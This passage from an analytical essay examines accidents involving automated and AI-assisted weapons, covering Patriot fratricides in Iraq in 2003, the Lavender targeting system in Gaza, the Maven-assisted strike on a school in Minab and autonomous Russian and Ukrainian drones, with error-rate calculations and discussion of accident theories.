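The other factors were present on every night of the war, and most belong under inadvertent risk. One was the list of characteristics the computer used to recognise an anti-radiation missile. Programmers had based it on the many types available worldwide, so it was very broad. The Ministry of Defence board thought it should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The rules of engagement did not make up for this, because they let a crew fire in self-defence at anything the computer classified as an anti-radiation missile.

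Identification equipment was unreliable throughout the force. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. British ground crews checked only Mode 4 before take-off. The instructions for flying without IFF were misleading, and a crew could follow them only if they knew the equipment had failed.

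The battery could also reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The British board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the unit was on its own, not that the computer was acting alone. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The planners who set the return routes had apparently not considered where the Patriots were or which way their missiles would fly.

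The failures that led to the Tornado's loss were linked, although Scharre describes them as failures of three independent systems: the computer's classification, the IFF and the human operator. The computer treated a missing IFF reply as one of the signs of a missile, and a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification altogether. The operators had learnt to accept the computer's classification. Similarly, the crew members on the *Vincennes* who supported the false report of a descent were not independent sources.

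### Many missiles, few aircraft

The remaining condition was an assumption about the kind of war the Patriot would fight. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the early 1970s, whose designers expected to face nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Hawley thinks this level of automation suited Safeguard, where the tolerance for risk was very high, but not the crowded lower sky where the Patriot works. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode. The 1991 Gulf War changed that, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step.

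Over 30 days in Iraq in 2003, the Defense Science Board counted 9 engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every engagement. How far a crew should trust an alarm depends partly on this ratio. The table shows the effect of three hypothetical error rates, assuming the computer detects every real missile.

| Chance of mistaking a friendly flight for a missile | False alarms in 41,000 flights | Share of alarms that are false, with 9 real missiles | Share that are false, with 900 real missiles |
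|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 31% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% | 4% |

If the computer mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, a crew facing 900 missiles would be right to fire at almost every alarm, but a crew facing 9 would be wrong nearly a third of the time with an equally accurate computer. The Tornado's crew died after a false alarm for an anti-radiation missile. A Central Command spokesperson listed Iraqi ballistic missiles, rockets and one cruise missile for Boese, but no anti-radiation missiles. If Iraq fired none, every anti-radiation missile alarm was false, however good the software.

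Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent. Measured against 41,000 flights, the same two losses give a rate of one in 20,500. The per-flight rate is useful to a pilot judging whether a flight is safe. An operator looking at an alarm needs the 18 per cent rate instead, because the flights that raised no alarm are no longer relevant. That rate is very imprecise, however, because it is based on only 11 engagements, and the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 2 and 52 per cent.

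### What automation bias does in one minute

Automation bias in a Patriot crew was closer to obedience than to laziness. The operators saw a symbol that the system had already classified, rather than an object they had to identify by sight, and they had a rule for how to respond. Their remaining task was to look for a reason not to fire, which is harder than looking for a reason to fire because it means searching for something that the display does not show.

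The crew's only check, an IFF query, could not distinguish a missile from a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, because neither would reply. The lack of a reply seemed to confirm the symbol, but the computer had already used it to choose that symbol, so the crew were counting the same evidence twice. They could have got independent evidence only from headquarters, which had a wider view of the airspace, or by waiting. The British board thought that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

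Waiting would have felt dangerous to the Patriot crews, because a real missile would have hit them, and they were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising general types of threat, but not false alarms. Scharre reports that an Army investigation later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

Long periods of quiet make this worse. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that it can be done. People are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, and the longer it works, the less they check it. When something odd happens, they have to work out what the machine is doing before they can correct it. Hawley argues that an automated system with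 a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

Still, "bias" may be the wrong word for what the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did. It suggests poor judgement, but they did what the Army had taught them. If a mistaken shot and a missed missile would each kill two people, the crew should fire whenever the missile is more likely to be real than not. Believing that an apparent missile was probably real might have been reasonable in the war they had trained for. In Iraq it was badly wrong, but nobody had given them the numbers. The fault then lies less in the crew's reasoning than in their starting assumptions, and a more sceptical operator with the same assumptions and the same minute to decide might well have fired too.

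### Is a person in the loop a safeguard?

In his 2016 report, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre uses the Patriot cases to argue for keeping people in the decision to attack. He argues that they limit how many mistakes follow a first one, though he does not claim that they prevent every mistake. The damage a failing weapon can do depends on how long it takes someone to step in, the size and number of its munitions, how fast it attacks and how far it can reach. If many copies run the same software, their potential damage has to be added together, because they probably all share the same flaws.

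One of Scharre's examples is the HARM, the missile that hit the Patriot radar. It flies for about four and a half minutes and is useful only against a radar whose position the pilot knows or suspects. The Harpy, a loitering weapon, searches for radars on its own for more than two and a half hours, over 30 times as long. Both could attack a friendly radar, but the F-16 pilot's mistake put one known radar at risk for a few minutes, while a Harpy prone to the same mistake could attack any radar it found across a wide area. Each Harpy can strike only once, but a drone that carried several missiles and needed no approval could keep attacking until it ran out.

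The events of 2003 partly support Scharre. There were about 60 Patriot batteries in the war, and after each shootdown commanders changed the rules before the batteries fired on more aircraft. But the operator approved the attack on the Tornado instead of stopping it. Scharre also argues that people make different mistakes, so thousands of them are unlikely to fail in the same way at once. His argument is less reassuring when the Army has taught them all to accept the same computer's answer. On 2 April, two batteries reported the same nonexistent missile.

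A Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight, so the attack on the F/A-18 could also have been stopped after launch. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley considered this unfair and thought the board was judging with hindsight.

### Normal accidents or poor organisation?

Normal accident theory is Perrow's view that serious accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. UNIDIR compares it with high reliability theory in a table taken from Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*. The two theories disagree about more than whether accidents are inevitable. High reliability theorists want an organisation to put safety first, add back-ups, let people on the spot respond to surprises and learn from its errors. Normal accident theorists argue that safety has to compete with other goals, that back-ups often cause accidents, and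 that nobody can train for situations nobody has imagined. They also think organisations learn badly, because people deny responsibility and make the record look better than it should.

Hawley and Scharre both treat the Patriot shootdowns as normal accidents, and the description fits the F/A-18 shootdown well. The standby rule contributed to it, even though commanders had added the rule as a safeguard because of the Tornado shootdown. The rule was sensible on its own, but combined with automatic mode, it meant that an order to prepare to fire made the system fire. The interference, the mode setting, the wording of the order and a jet in the wrong place were each manageable, but together they killed White within moments.

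The Tornado shootdown fits Perrow's idea of a system accident less well, because such accidents come from interactions that nobody foresaw, and people had foreseen much of this one. Exercises had shown that IFF worked badly and that Patriots targeted friendly aircraft. Without any new technology, somebody could have loaded the codes, narrowed the criteria for Iraq, or kept a battery without its communications equipment from firing on its own authority. Hawley says that the Army cut the experience and training of its crews after 1991 and ignored his warnings. A senior member of the Army's investigation told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in 2003. If so, it is hard to see the shootdowns as the unforeseeable result of complexity.

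A defender of normal accident theory could answer that the theory already accounts for ignored warnings, since organisations always have other priorities. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because an accident would then confirm it whether or not anyone had predicted it.

### What changed after 2003

If good organisation can prevent such accidents, the Army's reforms should have reduced them. The most effective change, and the crudest, came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force, which controlled the use of Patriots, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. There were no more Patriot launches in that war, so Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft. In Perrow's terms, the rule loosened the coupling by adding time between the alarm and the shot. But a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Hawley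 writes that the decision in effect took the Patriot out of the fight, and that by luck there were no more missiles to shoot at. Had one come, the result might have been another Dhahran. The restriction was a serious loss because until then the Patriots had done their main job well. They had engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles caused any damage or deaths.

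Similar limits on Patriot's authority were still in force when Hawley wrote in 2017. By then the Army also accepted that the system could be wrong. It had added checks to the chain of command and used cases like those of 2003 to teach operators to question the computer's classifications. Britain decided that every aircraft should confirm with a controller after take-off that its IFF was working, and that the Tornado's cockpit should warn of any IFF failure. Both measures directly address the fault that kept ZG710 from identifying itself.

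Scharre and Hawley disagree about whether the training worked. Scharre wrote in a 2016 footnote that the problems with the Patriot and its training had since been corrected. A year later, in a paper with a preface by Scharre, Hawley wrote that courses were not much longer than before and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar incidents continued to occur in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley led the Army's own work on the alertness of Patriot crews after 2003, so his account deserves more weight than Scharre's footnote.

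The accidents recurred in tests despite the reforms, which seems to support normal accident theory. But Hawley also says that Patriot units did not meet the standard of a high reliability organisation before 2003 and still did not in 2017. By his account, the Army made only some of the changes that high reliability theory calls for, so the theory has not been properly tested. Hawley draws on both theories. He thinks mistakes like those of 2003 will always be possible, but that longer training, harder practice cases and trust earned through experience would make them rarer. He does not want to abandon automation, because a large missile attack could overwhelm a crew that insisted on approving every shot.

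The difficulty extends beyond the Patriot and the Army. In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit a second. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many problems, some of them systemic. Judging the Patriot reforms would require knowing how many friendly aircraft crews engaged, and how many they correctly left alone, in tests before and after the changes. Hawley reports that such incidents continued but gives neither number, so the reforms may have brought a large improvement or none.

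## Target lists with a known error rate: AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Israeli intelligence officers in Gaza in 2023 reportedly knew how often their targeting program was wrong, unlike Patriot crews in 2003. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the news site Local Call, the Israeli military tested a program called Lavender, found that about one in ten of the people it marked as militants were not militants, and approved its lists anyway.

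Lavender recommends people as targets but is not itself a weapon; officers and pilots carry out the strikes. UNIDIR's definitions of failure and accident apply to weapons that select targets once launched, so read strictly, they do not cover Lavender. In 2016, UNIDIR borrowed the Defense Science Board's distinction between "autonomy at rest", meaning software that plans or advises, and "autonomy in motion", such as robots and vehicles. It warned that its definition might be too narrow if software at rest became closely involved in choosing targets before launch, which the officers say happened in Gaza.

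### How Lavender made its list

Six intelligence officers who had served in the war anonymously described the system to +972. In earlier wars, they said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and an officer had to cross-check the evidence on each one. After Hamas led the attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, regardless of rank. It had not routinely tracked the junior members, and there were too many to investigate one at a time.

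The military gave Lavender data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learnt which characteristics they shared, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target, so the length of the list changed with the threshold. At its peak, the list had about 37,000 people on it. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar program and gives examples of suspicious characteristics, such as changing phones every few months and belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

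About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the evidence behind each name. A senior officer, whom +972 calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that it was a man, since the army assumed the military wings had no women. Other software alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's house, and aircraft bombed the house, usually at night.

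The Israeli military denies most of this. Its statement, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The military said it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that analysts must examine every target independently.

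Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' claims, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully verify them without access to the systems. Both sides may be partly right, because the statement mostly describes rules and the officers describe practice. The denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to accept. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a program that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his unit ranks the results and sets a threshold, though he insisted that people make the decisions.

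The officers' accounts are not entirely consistent either. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but others said approval to adopt the lists automatically came about two weeks into the war, when by his account the bombing was ending. The figures are best treated as a detailed allegation by people with first-hand knowledge.

### Ten per cent of 37,000

If Lavender marked 37,000 people and was wrong about 10 per cent of them, it wrongly marked 3,700. This figure doesn't measure deaths, because the air force probably never attacked some of the 3,700, and because it leaves out everyone else in the houses the air force did bomb.

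The 10 per cent figure is also imprecise. If the sample contained 300 names, the true rate could plausibly have been between 7 and 14 per cent, or about 2,600 to 5,200 people. A more serious problem is that the army tested the list at one threshold and then used others. B. said that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets. A lower threshold adds names with lower scores, and more of these are probably wrong. The table shows an invented case in which 10 per cent of the original names and 30 per cent of the added ones are mistakes.

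| | Names | Wrongly marked | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| List at the tested threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| Names added by lowering it | 17,000 | 5,100 | 30% |
| Whole list | 37,000 | 7,100 | 19% |

An officer who relied on the tested figure would underestimate the errors in the whole list by almost half, and those among the names he was approving that day by two-thirds. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what past disasters can teach AI developers, gives a similar example from aviation. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. The subsystem worked differently in the airliner, Boeing did not tell the pilots about the differences, and fatal accidents followed.

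An officer deciding whether to bomb a marked man's house needs to know how likely it is that Lavender marked him by mistake, which is one in ten, just as a Patriot operator needs the error rate per alarm. Lavender looks much more accurate when its mistakes are measured against the whole population. Gaza had about 2.3 million people, so 3,700 mistakes would mean that it wrongly marked roughly one in 600 of those who were not militants.

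B. defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right that grieving analysts would have made more mistakes per name, though nobody has published their error rate. The number of people wrongly marked also depends on the length of the list. If analysts got 20 per cent of a list of 50 commanders wrong, they would mark 10 people by mistake. With half that error rate, Lavender's list of 37,000 would have included 3,700 people marked by mistake.

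### An assumption, a process and an arrangement

Lavender relied on an assumption about which data identify a fighter, because it could learn only from the examples people gave it. A source who worked with the military's data scientists said that these examples included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, such as civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. A program trained on rescue workers' phone records will find more people who communicate like rescue workers. The officers said that Lavender also flagged police, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. According to B., most of its mistakes came from phones that had passed from one person to another.

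Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Kroll and colleagues describe the same kind of error in American healthcare, where a program used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. Black patients spent less on care for the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been worried about bias.

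The assumption may also have distorted the test. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition of a Hamas operative as the training data, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification. The 90 per cent would then measure how well Lavender matched the army's definition, and the check could not have shown that the definition was too broad.

The process consisted of officers reviewing each name. At 20 seconds a name, the full list would take about 206 hours, which ten officers could finish in three working days. At an hour a name, the same ten would need about 460 working days. The short check could catch only one kind of mistake. If a militant had given his phone to his sister, her voice would reveal the error, but the check would miss it if he had given the phone to his brother. Like the Patriot crews, the officers received a finished classification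 and little evidence that might contradict it. More time would have helped only if they had used it to examine the raw intelligence.

The third condition was pressure for more targets. B. said superiors shouted at his unit to bring them more. Another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and only later thought of this as a serious decision. Such pressure worsens the other two conditions by lowering the threshold and shortening the review. RUSI concluded that the Israeli military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Kroll and colleagues find that constant rush and incentives that favour output over safety were among the conditions behind earlier disasters.

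Each condition made wrongful deaths more likely, but all three were also present for people who were marked but not attacked. The direct cause of a death was an order to strike a particular house on a particular night. B. could have refused, at least in principle, though his description of himself as adding only a "stamp of approval" suggests that the order may have been a formality and Lavender the real cause. If officers never refused in practice, Lavender and the aircraft together came close to being an autonomous weapon. That would be a reason to apply UNIDIR's definitions to the combination.

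### Accepted risk and unexamined risk

Something inadvertent happens through oversight. The effect of including civil defence workers in the training data was inadvertent if the army never considered it. But by the officers' account, the army knowingly accepted the 10 per cent error rate. They said it measured the rate, judged it good enough and told its staff to proceed, and one said that "mistakes were treated statistically".

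Armies accept error rates elsewhere too. The rules on scattered landmines allow for them, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a clause about "acceptable levels". No weapon is free of errors, so armies have to accept some rate, and an army that measures its rate behaves better than one that does not. "Inadvertent" is an awkward term here because, if a risk stops being inadvertent once somebody measures it, a commander can keep the milder word by never ordering a test. An unexamined risk may therefore deserve more blame than an accepted one, especially if it would have been easy to examine.

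The line between the two also depends on whose knowledge counts. The man who worked with the data scientists had noticed the problem with the training data and was bothered by it, so only those who approved the lists had left the assumption unexamined. Kroll and colleagues argue that disasters that look like freak events usually come from hazards that some people in the organisation knew about and others did not act on. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, for instance, some engineers knew that its rubber seals were dangerous in the cold. But Kroll and colleagues chose their cases from disasters. Organisations that never have one probably ignore plenty of warnings too, so an ignored warning is by itself a poor predictor of disaster.

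### Accident, collateral damage or neither

Suppose Lavender marks a baker as a target because his phone once belonged to a militant, and a bomb kills the baker, his wife and their two children.

The baker was outside the intended limits if Lavender was meant to mark only fighters, but it is less clear whether anything failed. Marking him was a failure if the standard was to mark fighters and no one else. However, the army reportedly approved a standard of being right nine times in ten, and one baker among ten marked men meets it, just as a batch of mines can be within its limits with a few live ones in it.

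His death isn't collateral damage either, because he was the target. The deaths of his wife and children look more like collateral damage, since the officer expected civilians in the house. According to +972's sources, the army at first allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The military denies setting such allowances by category and says it assesses each strike individually. Either way, the officer accepted the family's deaths on the assumption that a fighter was there. Without one, the strike had no military target to which their deaths could be incidental.

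It is therefore better to count all four as deaths within an accepted error rate, and to report them with the rate and the name of whoever approved it. They resemble the deaths in the farmhouse beside the tank, which the commander also foresaw, except that he knew which family he was endangering. A commander using a list knows only roughly how many of the people on it have been wrongly included.

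A measured error rate lets an army calculate how many people an extra check would save. If a second check had caught half of Lavender's errors, it would have taken 1,850 people off the list. Every army knows its soldiers sometimes shoot the wrong people, but that general awareness does not allow such a calculation, so not every mistaken killing belongs in this category.

### A thousand targets in a day

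The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds (Defense One, 2026). By 6 April the total had passed 13,000, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). That averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

American planners used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines more than 150 data sources. Senior officials said it identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). Staff once spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but Maven did much of that work in several minutes, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times (*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026).

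It is unclear how much AI contributed to the thousand strikes. The Homeland Security News Wire commentary *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* credits AI-assisted systems with helping to reach that pace, but doesn't estimate how much they helped. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the campaign resulted from months and in some cases years of planning, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. The first day may have been fast mainly because the planners already had a long list of targets. A list that takes years to build has a different weakness, because some of its entries go out of date.

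### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), a radio interview, gives a count of at least 156 dead, 120 of them children.

A preliminary military investigation found the United States responsible for the strike on a school in Iran, The New York Times (2026) reported in March. Officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base, but satellite images show that it had been fenced off from the base by 2016 and that it had playgrounds, according to Just Security. The Pentagon has not released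 its full report, so most of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed officials. In October 2026 officials planned to hold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

Those officials described a series of small mistakes. The planners assumed that a years-old database entry was still true. Nobody from the teams that work to prevent civilian harm reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut those teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's had gone from ten people to one. The officials could not say whether such a review would have raised doubts about the target. The order for an overwhelming first assault also left less time to finalise targets. The missiles seem to have hit what the planners aimed them at, so any failure was in the data and the people using it.

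Unlike Lavender's list, the US list had no known error rate. If one entry in 1,000 was out of date, US forces could expect about one strike on an outdated target on the first day and 13 by 6 April. If one in 100 was out of date, the figures would be about 10 and 130. Commanders who order 1,000 strikes in a day accept some risk of hitting outdated targets, but apparently nobody had estimated that risk.

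Accounts differ on whether staff overlooked the risk of the outdated entry or knowingly accepted it. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old information, the officials told Bloomberg, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, somebody knew about the risk and accepted it, though others may still have been relying on Maven. One analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not linked to the main targeting database.

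In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission wrote that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence", which puts the failure closer to an accepted risk than to an oversight. The finding is not a court judgment, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

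Kroll and colleagues recommend giving safety staff senior positions and rewarding people who habitually look for faults. The Pentagon had removed most of the staff who did this work on civilian harm. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work says it has already caught some. The function should help, but it could also encourage the reliance on Maven that contributed to the strike. Unless someone measures how many outdated entries it misses, officers will not know how much checking they still need to do themselves.

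## Drones that chose their own targets in Ukraine: when nobody knows what was intended

In Gaza and at Minab, people chose or approved each target before the attack, however briefly. In two cases from the war in Ukraine, people apparently sent armed drones to a place and left software to choose what to attack there. If the reports are right, these drones were autonomous weapons under the American definition, and nobody could have called them back. In the more recent case, nobody outside the Russian forces knows what the senders intended. In the earlier one, a drone maker has described an intention so broad that it covered almost any death.

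### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small fixed-wing drones reached the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia without emitting radio signals. Their operators had aimed them at a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

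Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators examined wreckage from this and other attacks. They told The New York Times, which published their findings on 24 August, that the drone had flown without a pilot and that its software had most likely selected the station's propane tanks as its target. The drone missed them because it failed to get round a building near the station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

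In most drones that use image recognition, a pilot picks the target and the software takes over for the last few seconds, so that the attack can continue if jamming cuts the radio link. The Zaporizhzhia drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator, so nobody picked a target during the flight. The software may not have picked one either, because a drone without an antenna could be following a programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out.

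The stronger evidence is a small Nvidia computer of a kind that sells for a few hundred dollars. Its contents were not encrypted, and the specialists found pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course. They also found code that they said listed the kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

It is less certain that this code was running in the drone that killed three people. The Times's reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and Nvidia confirmed that the computer they had photographed was its product. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the fatal drone, although Ukrainian officials said they had read the computer of the drone that struck the city. The investigators were all from one side of the war, and Russia has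 not publicly confirmed that the drone selected its own target, according to Outlook India. Rzeczpospolita reports that Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at a Washington research institute, said that if the findings prove correct, these were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. A year earlier, OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), a machine-written database entry, had claimed that another Russian drone model attacked groups of people, including at markets.

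It is also slightly uncertain where the drone exploded. Шподарева (2026) reported in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* that the regional governor said on the day that a drone had hit the grounds of the petrol station and damaged cars there. Drones attacked several of the city's petrol stations that day, so he may have been describing a different strike or speaking loosely. The later account is more detailed and probably more accurate, but if the governor was right, the drone came closer to doing what its senders wanted.

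Even if the investigators are right about everything, people chose the city and the petrol station, and the software chose only what to hit when the drone arrived. An article on the Ukrainian site Censor.net, *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, reports that the objects the drone had been trained to recognise included petrol stations. If it was searching for a petrol station in a place where its senders knew there was one, they had chosen the target and left only the details to the software.

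### One explosion and three possible aims

Applying UNIDIR's definition requires knowing what the people who sent the drones intended. They might have wanted to destroy fuel that they believed the Ukrainian army was using, to kill or frighten civilians, or to test a new weapon. The table applies the four questions to the same explosion under each assumption.

| | Military fuel | Civilians | A trial |
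|---|---|---|---|
| Did the system fail? | Yes, it missed the tanks | The drone missed, but the attack achieved its purpose | The drone missed, but the testers learnt something |
| Did a person come to harm? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Was the harm outside the intended limits? | Yes | No | Only if the testers had limits on whom they would hurt |
| What made the harm likelier without causing it? | Homes close to the target, and no way to call the drone off | The same conditions, but the homes were part of the plan | The same conditions, plus unproven software |
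| Result | Accident | Intended harm | Accident, or harm without any limit |

If the senders were targeting military fuel, the deaths are an accident under either of UNIDIR's wordings, because the drone failed and killed people it was not meant to kill. If a more accurate drone had hit the tanks and killed a customer whose death the senders foresaw, that death would have been collateral damage rather than an accident.

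If the senders wanted to hurt civilians, the tanks were only a means of causing a bigger explosion. The drone missed them but still killed the kind of people its senders wanted to kill. The event would then resemble the hypothetical case in which a drone struck the second tank in a column instead of the first, where the drone failed but stayed within its limits. The crowded surroundings would not be an inadvertent risk either, because the senders were counting on them.

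The trial is harder to classify. Even a miss can be a useful result if the aim is to learn whether software trained on pictures can find a tank in a real street. The deaths were an accident if the testers meant nobody to be hurt, but that is unlikely because they used live warheads in an enemy city. More likely, they did not care who was hurt. In that case they had set no limit on whom the drone could harm, so it could not exceed one, just as a minefield cannot stay dangerous longer than intended if its makers never thought about when it should become safe.

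### What evidence could settle it

The software for recognising propane tanks found in the wreckage does not help to decide between these aims, because a unit attacking the army's fuel, a unit attacking civilians and a team of testers might all have loaded it. Code that listed people as targets would have helped. Such systems can learn categories as broad as "person" or "military truck", according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, and a drone that searched a city street for people would leave little doubt about its senders' aim.

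When a drone has a pilot, its movements are better evidence of what someone intended. In the city of Kherson, a Russian drone took off from a roof and followed Anastasia Pavlenko, a 23-year-old on a bicycle, for nearly 300 metres before dropping a munition that injured her, according to Human Rights Watch's *Russia uses drones to target civilians in alarming development* (2025). The pursuit makes it hard to believe that the pilot mistook the target. When software steers a drone, its movements show what the program responded to but not why somebody sent it.

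The remaining evidence of intent is the pattern of attacks. Almost two weeks before the explosion, Zaporizhzhia's governor was planning mobile filling stations because drones kept attacking the fixed ones, according to UNN's *Через атаки рф дронами у Запоріжжі планують запустити мобільні АЗС*. UNN's *Армия рф атаковала АЗС в Запорожье* reported that a drone set another station on fire and killed one person later in the week of the explosion. Ukrainian authorities opened a war-crimes case that includes intentional killing, according to Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви*. But such a case begins with an allegation, and repeated attacks on petrol stations are consistent with targeting either the army's fuel or the public.

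There is more direct evidence of a trial. Interfax-Ukraine's *У компанії "Генерал Черешня" заявили про перші успішні ураження російського безпілотника "Молнія* carries a statement from a maker of interceptor drones that Russia was testing a version of its Molniya drone with AI components near Zaporizhzhia, and launching up to ten a day on average. The company sells interceptors, so it has a reason to stress the threat. But Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, also described a Molniya that carried only a camera and a computer. In Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*, he says Russia had been using a different model, the V2U, to train its neural network. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, thinks the Russians are looking for the technology's mistakes so they can correct them.

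A trial is therefore the best-supported of the three aims, but it does not exclude the other two, since an army can test a weapon on something it also wants to destroy. After weeks of attacks on petrol stations in a city, the planners are very unlikely to have been surprised that civilians died. If the aim was to cut off military fuel, the deaths therefore look more like foreseen harm than an accident, but this does not show that killing civilians was the purpose.

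There may not have been a single intention. The programmers who chose the categories, the commander who ordered the flights and the crew who picked the petrol station could each have had a different aim. UNIDIR's definition assumes that somebody's intention counts but doesn't specify whose. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in a legal commentary, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This is probably true, but a person can choose a category because of the victims likely to be near it.

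### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The earlier case became public on 10 June 2026, when New Scientist published an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker (Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) gives the date). He said Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front line in 2024 in what he called "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) puts the test near Bakhmut, and a later article in the same journal puts it near Chasiv Yar, just to the west.

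AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", by which he meant everything the drones found in a particular area. The drones sent back no video and had no other link to their operators. Human-piloted drones flew over afterwards to inspect the results, which included "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated the trial.

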